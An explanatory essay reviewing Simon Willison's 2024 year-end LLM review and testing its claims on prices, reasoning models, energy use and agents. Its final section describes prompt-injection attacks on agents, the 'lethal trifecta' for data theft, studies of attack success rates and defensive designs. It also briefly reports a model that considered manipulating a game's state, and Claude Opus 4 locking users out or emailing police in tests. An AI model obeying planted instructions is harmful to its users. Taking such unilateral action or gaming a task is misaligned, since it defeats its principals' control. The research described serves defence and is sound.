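# Simon Willison's "Things we learned about LLMs in 2024" and how its judgments held up

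## What the review said and how it was made

*Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* is a review of the year in large language models (LLMs) that the programmer Simon Willison published on his blog on 31 December 2024. LLMs are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, code and other output in response to a prompt. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on them. Willison reported that the models had become much better and much cheaper during 2024. He also reported that hardly anyone had made progress on a basic security flaw in them, that there was little substance to the talk of AI "agents", and that developers badly needed better tests. Readers can now check most of these claims against later events.

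Willison is a software developer. He co-created Django, a toolkit for making websites in the programming language Python, and co-founded Lanyrd, a start-up that the ticketing company Eventbrite bought. He now works independently on Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data, and on LLM, a program for sending prompts to models from a computer's command line. He has kept his blog since 2002. On his *About me* page, he says he coined the term "prompt injection", an attack in which a model reads an outsider's text during a task and follows it as if it were an instruction. People began discussing the attack in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

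The 2024 review is the second in a yearly series. Willison's *LLMs annual review* page lists the reviews at about 3,000 words for 2023, 7,500 for 2024 and 8,300 for 2025. Some worries carry over from year to year. Willison (2023) already had a section titled "Gullibility is the biggest unsolved problem", where gullibility means a model's tendency to believe and act on whatever text it receives. After the 2024 review, he published a separate set of predictions on 10 January 2025. He then revisited some of his earlier judgments in the third review, *2025: The year in LLMs*, published on 31 December 2025.

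Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. Companies charge by the token and usually quote a price per million. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. In 2023 most models accepted 4,096 or 8,192; by the end of 2024 every serious provider offered more than 100,000, and Google's Gemini accepted up to two million. This mattered to Willison because a prompt could now hold a whole book, or enough example code to show a model how to solve a programming problem. Another review of the same year, FastML's *Large language models in 2024*, credited longer contexts with reducing invented answers, since a model could rely more on the text in the prompt and less on what it had learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are available for anyone to download and run. Meta's Llama was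 the best-known family of these models in 2024.

### The nineteen findings

Willison set out his findings under nineteen headings, in no strict order. Grouped by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | What Willison reported |
|---|---|
| Models and prices (10) | Many laboratories had passed GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023 that none of them had beaten a year earlier. Some models of that class ran on his laptop. Prices had crashed. Models that accept images were common, with audio and video following. Live voice and camera conversations had arrived. Any leading model could build a small app from a prompt. Apple's AI features were poor, though its MLX software for running models was excellent. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a nearly leading model for under $6 million. Training on model-written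 text worked well. |
| Access (1) | The best models had been free to most of the world for only a few months. |
| Agents and gullibility (1) | Agents "still haven't really happened yet". |
| Evals (1) | Writing good automated tests was the skill developers most needed. |
| Energy (2) | The impact of a single prompt had fallen. The impact of building data centres had become much worse. |
| Public understanding (4) | Unwanted AI content had a name, "slop". LLMs had become harder to use. Knowledge of them was very unevenly spread. They needed better criticism. |

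Willison wrote that laboratories were deliberately creating synthetic text to train their models. Meta, for example, had used more than 25 million synthetic examples to refine Llama 3.3 70B. He thought the days of training on an indiscriminate scrape of the web were over. He was responding to a common belief that LLMs would get worse as AI text filled the web. That belief came from research on "model collapse", in which models degrade when they train on other models' output. Researchers had described the problem in 2023, and a paper in *Nature* repeated the warning in July 2024.

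### Users, critics and slop

Much of the review's last third is about how people use and judge LLMs. Willison called LLMs "chainsaws disguised as kitchen knives" because a chat box looks simple but takes a good deal of experience to use well. ChatGPT users, for example, could pick GPT-4o, which could search the web and run code, or o1, which could do neither and would pretend to if asked. Willison compared new users to someone who has never used a computer being given a Linux terminal. He wrote that some people ended up using ChatGPT screenshots to try to win arguments, though anyone can get a model to output almost anything, and that others, often better informed, rejected LLMs because they couldn't see how anything with so many flaws could be useful.

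Willison wanted far more teaching material, from better teachers than "AI grifters with bombastic Twitter threads". Doug Belshaw took up this point in *We need to do a lot better than outsourcing AI education* and added that people ask for training on new technology, but this technology is hard to teach.

Willison called for better criticism of LLMs out of the same concern. He accepted many of the critics' points, including those about environmental damage, the ethics of the training data, unreliability and the threat to jobs. But he objected to dismissing the whole field as "environmentally catastrophic plagiarism machines that constantly make things up", "no matter how much truth that represents". People who decide how organisations use LLMs were already making bad decisions because of hype, and he thought critics who denied that any good uses existed would do little to help them. In 2023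 he had quoted a version of this argument by Danilo Campos, who wrote that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone who has found it useful. A passage he quoted in April 2024 is a fair guide to the kind of criticism he preferred. In it, the writer Molly White called the technology "kind of useful, mostly in mundane ways", and denied that anyone could build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on that.

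Willison helped to spread the word "slop" as a criticism of AI content. In May 2024 he picked up a tweet by a user called deepfates, who had noticed that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Willison narrowed the definition to AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", and the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* soon quoted him on it. The word was a candidate for Oxford's word of the year for 2024 but lost to "brain rot". Merriam-Webster chose it for 2025, defining it as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity by means of AI. Because the dictionary's definition depends on quality, it might not cover a polished AI-generated report that nobody asked for and nobody checked, which Willison's definition would include.

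### Where the evidence came from

Most of the evidence comes from Willison's own use of the models. For instance, he wrote up all 14 of the small tools he built in one week of October with Claude Artifacts, a feature that lets Claude write an interactive app and run it inside the chat window.

Willison's most useful evidence probably came from his laptop, a 2023 MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. When he first ran a language model on it in March 2023, it could barely run one in the class of GPT-3, the generation before GPT-4. In December 2024 the same machine ran Llama 3.3 70B, which he put in the GPT-4 class. Because the hardware was the same, the gain had to come from the models and the software that runs them. This is about as close as the review gets to a controlled comparison, though "GPT-4 class" is a loose label, and he could run Llama but seldom did because it took up so much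 memory.

Willison took OpenAI's December 2023 prices from the Internet Archive's copy of its price list and set current prices beside them, so anyone can redo the sums. He relied on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes, to judge quality. He also drew on his own archive. The review closes with a list of the long posts about LLMs he had written during the year, which he produced with a database query that Claude wrote for him. Those posts record what he thought in June or September, before he knew how the year would end. He makes a point of naming the people whose work he links to, which makes his claims easier to trace. Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025), on John Gruber's technology blog, singled out this habit for praise.

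This is good evidence of what a skilled developer could do with LLMs at the end of 2024, and of what he would have paid. It is weak evidence about typical users, as Willison's own remarks about chainsaws imply. He also didn't compare people who had the tools with people who didn't, so the review doesn't show how much time those 14 tools saved or whether they were worth making. He sometimes points out his own blind spots. In the 2025 review, he hoped that slop would be less bad than people feared, but added that he doesn't use Facebook, filters his other feeds carefully, and might be "innocently unaware" of a large and growing amount of it.

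Some of his evidence came from unnamed sources. He had it "on good authority" that neither Google's Gemini nor Amazon's Nova ran prompts at a loss. When the subject came up again in June 2025, in a discussion of jsnell's *LLMs are cheap* on the programmers' forum Lobsters, he described one source only as someone he trusted at Google.

Willison is open about his contacts with LLM companies. He mentions in the review that his post on Gemini's video abilities earned him a brief appearance in the keynote of Google's developer conference in May 2024. On his disclosures page he writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google's Gemini team often invite him to preview products, frequently under non-disclosure agreements or embargoes, and that free credits and event invitations often come with this. He says he has taken no payment from companies that sell LLMs, except from OpenAI for his time at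 a preview of GPT-5, which came after the review. Early access helps him test products quickly, but he could lose it, and readers have to judge whether that affected what he wrote.

### Records, forecasts and explanations

Willison recorded what had happened, forecast what would happen and explained why, sometimes within a single paragraph. His finding about access does all three. He recorded that OpenAI made GPT-4o, then one of the three best models available, free to all users in May 2024, and the company's announcement is enough to confirm this. In December OpenAI put its most capable model, o1 Pro, behind a $200-a-month subscription, and Willison wrote that the days of free access to the best models were unlikely to return, a forecast that only later events could test. His reason was that models like o1 get better results by using more computation on each answer. This explanation could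 be wrong even if the forecast came true, because a company can have other motives for charging. Checking it would take evidence about what the answers cost to produce.

The passage on agents is structured the same way. Willison wrote that agents hadn't arrived, and he doubted they would be much use because LLMs are gullible.

Few of the review's forecasts have a date, though Willison did expect prompt-driven app building to appear in a wide range of products in 2025. His January 2025 predictions are much more definite, with horizons of one, three and six years. He introduced them by saying he had "never been brave enough" to make public predictions before. It would be unfair to treat the review's forecasts as equally precise.

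The review barely covers models that pursue their own aims. The dangers Willison described in 2024 came from outsiders who plant instructions, companies that overbuild and users who trust too much. The models he described were typically too ready to believe people. The closest the review comes to the subject is a title in its closing list of posts, which refers to Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, as "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". Two days after the review, in January 2025, Willison posted an excerpt from the log of a model that considered manipulating the state of a game when facing a powerful game engine. By the end of 2025 he was giving the theme its own section, on Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes lock users out of systems or email the press and the police in test scenarios where the users were doing something seriously wrong and its instructions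 told it to take initiative.

### How readers received it

The first responses were warm. Gruber (2025) wrote on 2 January that nobody was doing a better job of helping people understand the technology, and quoted the technologist Anil Dash, who called Willison the "most credible, most independent, most honest" observer of the field. That month, the podcast Latent Space devoted an episode to the review for listeners who were comfortable with technology but not technical. According to Willison's *Weeknotes* (2025), he fell out "with most of the internet" soon after publishing the review, but the dispute was over whether phones listen in on people to target advertisements.

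FastML called progress in 2024 incremental and compared the work to "plowing a field with an ox". Willison argued that people who thought improvement had slowed often overlooked the models' new ability to handle images, audio and video.

Baldur Bjarnason raised a deeper objection in 2025. His *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* wasn't about the review, but its argument applies to it. Bjarnason held that individuals can hardly ever judge generative models by trying them. The tools trigger biases in their users, their results vary wildly, and their harms fall unevenly, as a drug's do, so one user's experience reveals little about the effect on an organisation or a society. Research on software productivity is too poor to settle the question, and so much money is going into AI that nearly every institution has a stake in the answer. People who half-understand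 the technology then rely on peers and authorities, who are probably biased too. This last point applies to the review's reception, since Gruber and Dash were recommending Willison as an authority to rely on.

Willison had already answered an earlier version of the argument on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the reader site frontpage reproduces. He suggested that Bjarnason, an outspoken sceptic, might be falling for the self-deception he described, and hoped Bjarnason would reconsider if good research went against him. Willison didn't expect such research soon, because most of the academic papers he had read on developers' productivity had disappointed him and he thought productivity notoriously hard to measure.

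The two men agree that the research is poor but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Willison's reply is fair, but a sceptic's bias doesn't make an enthusiast's trials more reliable. The objection weakens Willison's assurance that there is "genuine value to be had here", which relies on his sense of his own productivity, but it doesn't affect factual claims such as a list of prices or the fact that a model fits into 64 gigabytes of memory.

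## Better models, falling prices and energy use

At the end of 2024 Willison counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. Google was the first to pass it, in February 2024, and the 18 organisations included Princeton University. The Arena ranking has flaws, but test scores also support the claim that newer models had surpassed GPT-4. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists GPT-4 at 33% on it and Microsoft's Phi 4, released in December 2024, at 53%.

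Phi 4 has only 14 billion parameters and fits on a good laptop, so it also supports the claim that laptops could run models of GPT-4's class. Whether it belongs in that class depends on the test, though. GPT-4 scores 86% on MMLU, a broad exam that rewards general knowledge, and Epoch AI doesn't list Phi 4 among the models that match that score. Small models probably have less room to store facts.

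### Open-weight models after 2024

In January 2025 the French company Mistral released Mistral Small 3, which Willison thought was about as good as Llama 3.3 70B while using around a third of the memory. He could now keep his other programs open while running a model that good. Models of 20 to 32 billion parameters kept improving through the year, but so did the models that companies host in data centres. By December he still hadn't found a local model he trusted to run a coding agent, a program that writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Such an agent may have to call other software hundreds of times in one job without making a mistake.

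Meta lost its lead in open-weight models to Chinese companies that year. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models it released in April had 109 billion parameters, too many for Willison's laptop. Willison reproduced a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of 30 December, in which the top five open-weight models were all Chinese. GLM-4.7 led with 68 points, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came sixth with 61.

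*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices in November 2025, while closed models mostly had the highest scores. This was still roughly true in late 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. The commercial gap is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

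### What a token buys

Companies charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Willison calculated what it would cost to have Google's cheapest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, describe all 68,000 photos in his library. Each photo needed 260 input tokens and about 100 output tokens. That makes 17.68 million input tokens at $0.0375 per million, or $0.66, and 6.8 million output tokens at $0.15 per million, or $1.02. The total was $1.68, so little that he did the calculation three times. OpenAI now also prices cached input separately, charging a lower rate to reuse text the model has recently processed.

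OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in December 2023. A year later, GPT-4o cost $2.50, a twelfth of GPT-4's price, and GPT-4o mini cost $0.15, 1/200 of it. The late 2026 prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

| Date | Model | Dollars per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 30.00 |
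| December 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | 2.50 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 0.15 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 |

On this evidence, the crash in list prices was mostly over by the time Willison described it. In two years, the price of OpenAI's everyday model has fallen from $2.50 to $2, and that of its cheapest model from 15 cents to 10. With the same token counts, the photo job would cost $5.17 on GPT-6 Luna, about three times what Google would have charged in 2024. But today's models are far more capable than their predecessors, so the price of a fixed level of ability is a more useful measure.

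That price has kept falling. Epoch AI calculated that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold a year, while the rates for other tests and performance levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Its data can also be used to check Willison's factor of 200. By the end of 2024, the cheapest listed model that matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost about 310 times less than GPT-4. The cheapest listed match on MMLU cost only 17 times less, until Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the factor to about 210 in February 2025. Willison was right about the scale of the fall, though perhaps a few weeks early on MMLU.

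Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline using a better method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest available price, then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with equal scores. It fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their figure is lower partly because newer models use more tokens to reach an answer, which a price per token does not reflect. Epoch AI accepts this point about its earlier study in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) and also puts the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

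*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It gives halving times of 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and 1.55 years for the middle class, or falls of about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These prices fell much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability, as one would expect if companies pass on most of their gains by selling a better model at a similar price.

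Willison attributed the price crash to competition and efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing open-weight and closed models. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. Closed models' prices fell somewhat faster, which suggests that their makers' margins were shrinking. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data. This was the largest of the three factors, so Willison had the causes right, and efficiency seems to have mattered more than competition.

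### Reasoning models and the cost of a finished task

The best models have become cheaper per token but more expensive to run on benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 for input and $40 for output. The model before Claude Fable 5.2 cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. It rose partly because the models are bigger and partly because of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024.

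Reasoning models build on a 2022 finding that a model often does better on a problem if the prompt gets it to write out its working first. Laboratories then trained models to do this by default. They start with an ordinary LLM and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known results or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training program rewards correct answers by adjusting the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the model breaks problems into steps and tries another approach when one fails, although nobody programmed those strategies. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison quotes, credited longer training of this kind with most of the progress in 2025.

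When someone uses the finished model, it writes "reasoning tokens" before its answer, and the user often sees only a summary of them. Providers bill them as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost 0.3 cents. If the model first wrote 10,000 reasoning tokens, the output would cost 10.3 cents, 34 times as much at the same price per token. The extra tokens often improve the answer, so people who want the best results pay for them. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run.

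The cost of a task can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million on a low reasoning setting. Its tokens were more expensive, but the run cost about a third as much.

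The philosopher Toby Ord thinks high running costs will persist. He argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reasoning training must typically increase 10,000-fold to improve a model as much as a 100-fold increase in computation per answer. Laboratories could afford such increases while they were starting from very little, but he thinks they soon won't be able to, and further gains will have to come mostly from longer and more expensive answers. Epoch AI replies that Ord read the slopes off a few published charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. It also points out that high costs are temporary for any particular task. If costs fall 10-fold a year, a job that costs $50,000 today will cost $500 in two years.

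Both can be right, because Ord describes the newest tasks and Epoch AI describes last year's. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so real work may not be getting cheaper quite as fast as benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 with an impressive result on a puzzle test, which had probably cost over $1 million in computing. Willison doubted that many people had problems worth that much and said he certainly didn't, though he called reasoning models "a genuine next step". A year later he admitted that it had taken him a while to see what reasoning was for. The first demonstrations were logic puzzles and counting the letters in "strawberry", neither of which he needed. Reasoning turned out to be valuable for using tools. A reasoning model can plan a search,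 read the results and change its plan, or trace an error through a large body of code to its cause.

His doubt about million-dollar answers was reasonable, and nothing he wrote in 2025 contradicts it. But he underestimated how many ordinary tasks would benefit from a moderate amount of extra computation, repeated many times.

### Free and paid access

Because of the same extra computation, Willison predicted that free access to the best models had ended, "likely permanently". In August 2025, OpenAI cast doubt on that forecast by making GPT-5 the default model for everyone, including free users. But free users had tight limits, and the most powerful version, GPT-5 Pro, required the $200 subscription. Early in 2026, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), free users could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-5.2 Instant.

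OpenAI has since given free users more. In August 2026 it promised them unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and a button that gives the model longer to think, while paying users got the stronger Sol. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (2026) reported that OpenAI began extending GPT-6 to free users in October. The strongest models still cost money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists GPT-6 Astra only under paid plans, and Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 in its apps only to subscribers. The forecast has therefore held for the very best models, although free users now get reasoning models, which might have seemed doubtful from the cost argument alone.

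Cheaper computation wouldn't give everyone access to every ability, because Anthropic restricts some abilities to prevent misuse. Willison didn't give this reason for limited access. Anthropic requires security teams to apply for the advanced hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, because criminals could use them too. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology or computer security, a weaker model answers it, even for paying users.

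Willison eventually decided that the expensive subscriptions were worth paying for. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had a plan at $200 a month and Google had one at $249. Willison had already paid $100 a month for Claude and intended to upgrade to the $200 plan. Coding agents use so many tokens that he thought the subscription was substantially cheaper than paying per token.

### DeepSeek and the cost of training

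DeepSeek released its v3 model on Christmas Day 2024, and it scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in tests. The training cost of $5,576,000 impressed Willison most. That is 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the development of R1, the reasoning model whose output DeepSeek used to help train v3, so a rival starting from nothing couldn't have built v3 for $6 million.

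The comparison with Meta holds up better because it is between two training runs. Llama 3.1 405B took 30,840,000 chip-hours, 11 times as many, and scored slightly worse. At the same $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $62 million.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost about $593 billion of its market value in a day, as investors worried that American companies no longer dominated AI. The shares soon recovered. Willison had called DeepSeek v3 "a fantastic sign that training costs can and should continue to drop". Perhaps they have dropped for a given level of ability, but the leading companies' budgets rose. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

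R1's part in training v3 is also an example of the use of synthetic data. According to Microsoft's report on Phi 4, which Willison quotes, a model can follow the reasoning in synthetic text more easily than in much human writing, because each token was written by a model on the basis of the tokens before it. The "model collapse" research had tested indiscriminate training on synthetic text, whereas laboratories choose and check what they use. Models kept improving through 2025 and 2026, so Willison was right that collapse wasn't happening.

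### Energy per prompt and the data-centre buildout

Willison inferred that individual prompts had become less harmful to the environment, because companies that charged so little without making a loss must be using little electricity. Low prices are weak evidence of this, since they can also come from thinner profit margins, and electricity is a small part of the expense. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

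Better evidence came in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in February that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 in June but didn't explain how he calculated it. In August Google published a measurement of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, including cooling and idle machines, and said the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. An electric car would travel less than two metres on 0.34 watt-hours. Willison's view that users needn't feel guilty about most prompts looks right for short chats.

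Short chats also use a modest amount of energy in total. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, a steady draw of 35 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre can draw 28 times as much. Even if the number of prompts had grown tenfold since then, they would need little more than a third of that data centre's power.

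So companies must be building for training, images and video, agents, and demand they expect later, rather than for short chats. Willison compared the construction to the railway booms of the nineteenth century, which left useful lines along with bankruptcies and environmental damage. He thought DeepSeek's low costs were a sign that much of the construction might be unnecessary. The boom has continued. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. It is harder to say whether they are overbuilding. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, which suggests real demand, but the railway booms led to bankruptcies even though there was real demand for rail travel.

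By the end of 2025 Willison was explaining the demand with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently may increase its total use. As tokens got cheaper, people found more intensive uses for them, above all coding agents. He also noted growing local opposition to data centres. He thought complaints about their water use were mostly overblown and worried more about energy, carbon emissions and noise.

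Agents are also why the 2025 figures can't settle the energy question. An agent sends its growing record of the job back to the model at every step. If it takes 100 steps and the record averages 50,000 tokens, the model takes in 5 million tokens, compared with perhaps a few hundred in a short chat. Caching saves much of the repeated work, but a single typed prompt may still set off all these steps. Google's median doesn't reflect such cases, since a few very long runs could use most of the electricity without changing it. Estimating the energy agents use would require measuring the energy per finished job and the number of jobs people run.

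## Gullible models, prompt injection and the doubt about agents

Willison was doubtful about agents because LLMs are gullible. A model that treats whatever it reads as true can't tell truth from fiction, or reliably tell its user's instructions from those an outsider has put in a web page or an email. A system that makes decisions for someone has to do both. At the end of 2024, Willison was beginning to think that the most popular idea of agents depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any job a person can.

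Gullibility can lead a model to accept a falsehood or to obey the wrong person. As an example of the first, Willison cited Google Search, which described a nonexistent film, *Encanto 2*, because it had summarised a page from a fan-fiction wiki. That page wasn't an attack on Google, whereas in a prompt injection someone plants instructions on purpose. A safeguard against planted instructions may do nothing about ordinary falsehoods.

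Willison also complained that people who talked about agents rarely said what they meant. He had collected 211 definitions on Twitter and saw two main camps. Some people meant a system that acts for you, as a travel agent does. Others meant an LLM that can use tools, such as a search engine or code interpreter, in a loop until it has solved a problem. His doubts were mostly about the first kind, but he also asked how good "even a research tool" could be if it couldn't distinguish truth from fiction.

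Ten days later, in the January 2025 predictions kept on his *predictions* page (Willison, 2026), he forecast more specifically that agents in the travel-agent sense would "fail to happen, again" that year. He made an exception for coding and research assistants because they already worked. Google's Deep Research, for example, had consulted dozens of websites for him and found a survey of the largest brown pelican roosts on the US West Coast. He thought giving an LLM a credit card was a really bad idea because it might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains.

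### The lethal trifecta

An LLM takes in its user's request and the web page it is reading as one sequence of tokens. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as if it were part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to do this inside an LLM. Developers tag each piece of text with its source, but Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research appears among Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* (2026), found that models give more weight to a text's style than to its tags. When the researchers changed the style of hostile text but kept its meaning, their attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

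In June 2025, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal data through an agent that can see private data, reads text the attacker might have written, and can send information out. An email assistant meets all three conditions because it reads its owner's messages, anyone can write to it, and it can reply. Researchers had just demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on GitLab's Duo chatbot and on GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Vendors usually respond by blocking the route the data took out. They can't do that for users who combine tools from several suppliers, and Willison advised those users to avoid any setup that meets all three conditions.

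The trifecta is only about theft. An agent that can't send data to an attacker may still delete files or book the wrong flight.

### How often attacks succeed

Willison had seen "precious little progress" on prompt injection in 2024, and there was still little for most of 2025. That October, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tried a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, models trained to produce attacks, and a competition with more than 500 people. They broke all 12 defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%. MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks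 but 96% of the adapted ones.

Two of the 12 defences are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so not all of the evidence is about prompt injection. The researchers also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, they could see a confidence score after each attempt. They showed that the defences can be broken, but didn't try to measure how much work a real attacker would need to do to break them.

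The competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often prompt injection succeeds. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. To win, the participant usually had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action and to hide this from the user in its reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

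The conditions favored attackers more than real ones would. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to deceive. More capable models weren't clearly safer, and the maker's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

Even 0.5% is a high rate for an agent that reads a lot of outside text. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

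1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, that is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Sending 200 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been evenly spread, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios were probably much riskier than average and others much safer, and someone who sets up an agent may not know which kind of task they have given it.

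*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a higher average success rate for attacks, 19.6% without defences. It tested 19 models on 40 long command-line jobs, with 56 kinds of attack planted in places such as files and program output. Many of the models were old or small, so the average isn't an estimate for today's best. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't a good guide either, because a spending limit cut its runs short. The GPT-5 result is more worrying because the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Attacks on it succeeded 26.3% of the time, yet it finished the user's own task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

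Instructing the models to ignore injected commands cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of jobs where the models were especially vulnerable. But Nguyen and colleagues used prepared attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who adapted to the instructions would succeed more often.

### Better training and safer designs

The best models have become much harder to deceive. In June 2026 Willison (2026) wrote about a challenge set by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his assistant and try to extract a secret from it. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison accepted that the laboratories' training was working. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker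 might get through.

Anthropic made a bolder claim in August about the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a separate model checks each action before it runs. Anthropic had commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models. Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. The 720 attacks came from only 72 scenarios, so they may not have been independent of each other. Even if they were, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would be consistent with the result.

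Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model didn't follow a planted instruction but ran a file without detecting that it was malicious. The harm to the computer's owner would be the same either way. Auto mode is still better than asking people to approve every action. In a study Anthropic published, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through their work, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

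Other developers assume that a model will sometimes be deceived, and limit what it can then do. A 2025 paper on design patterns, which Willison recommends, describes six ways to do this. Its principle is that untrusted text must not be able to set off any action that matters once an agent has read it. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, has one model turn the user's request into a plan before any outside text comes in. A second model reads the outside text but can't use tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before it allows an action. OpenAI's simpler Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT, even if an attacker has deceived the model. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences of this kind, because they don't think training is enough.

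These designs make agents less flexible. An agent that has to follow a plan made in advance can't easily change course because of something it reads, and people often want an agent to do exactly that. The designs also work better against planted instructions than against planted facts, so an agent could still book a hotel because of fake reviews.

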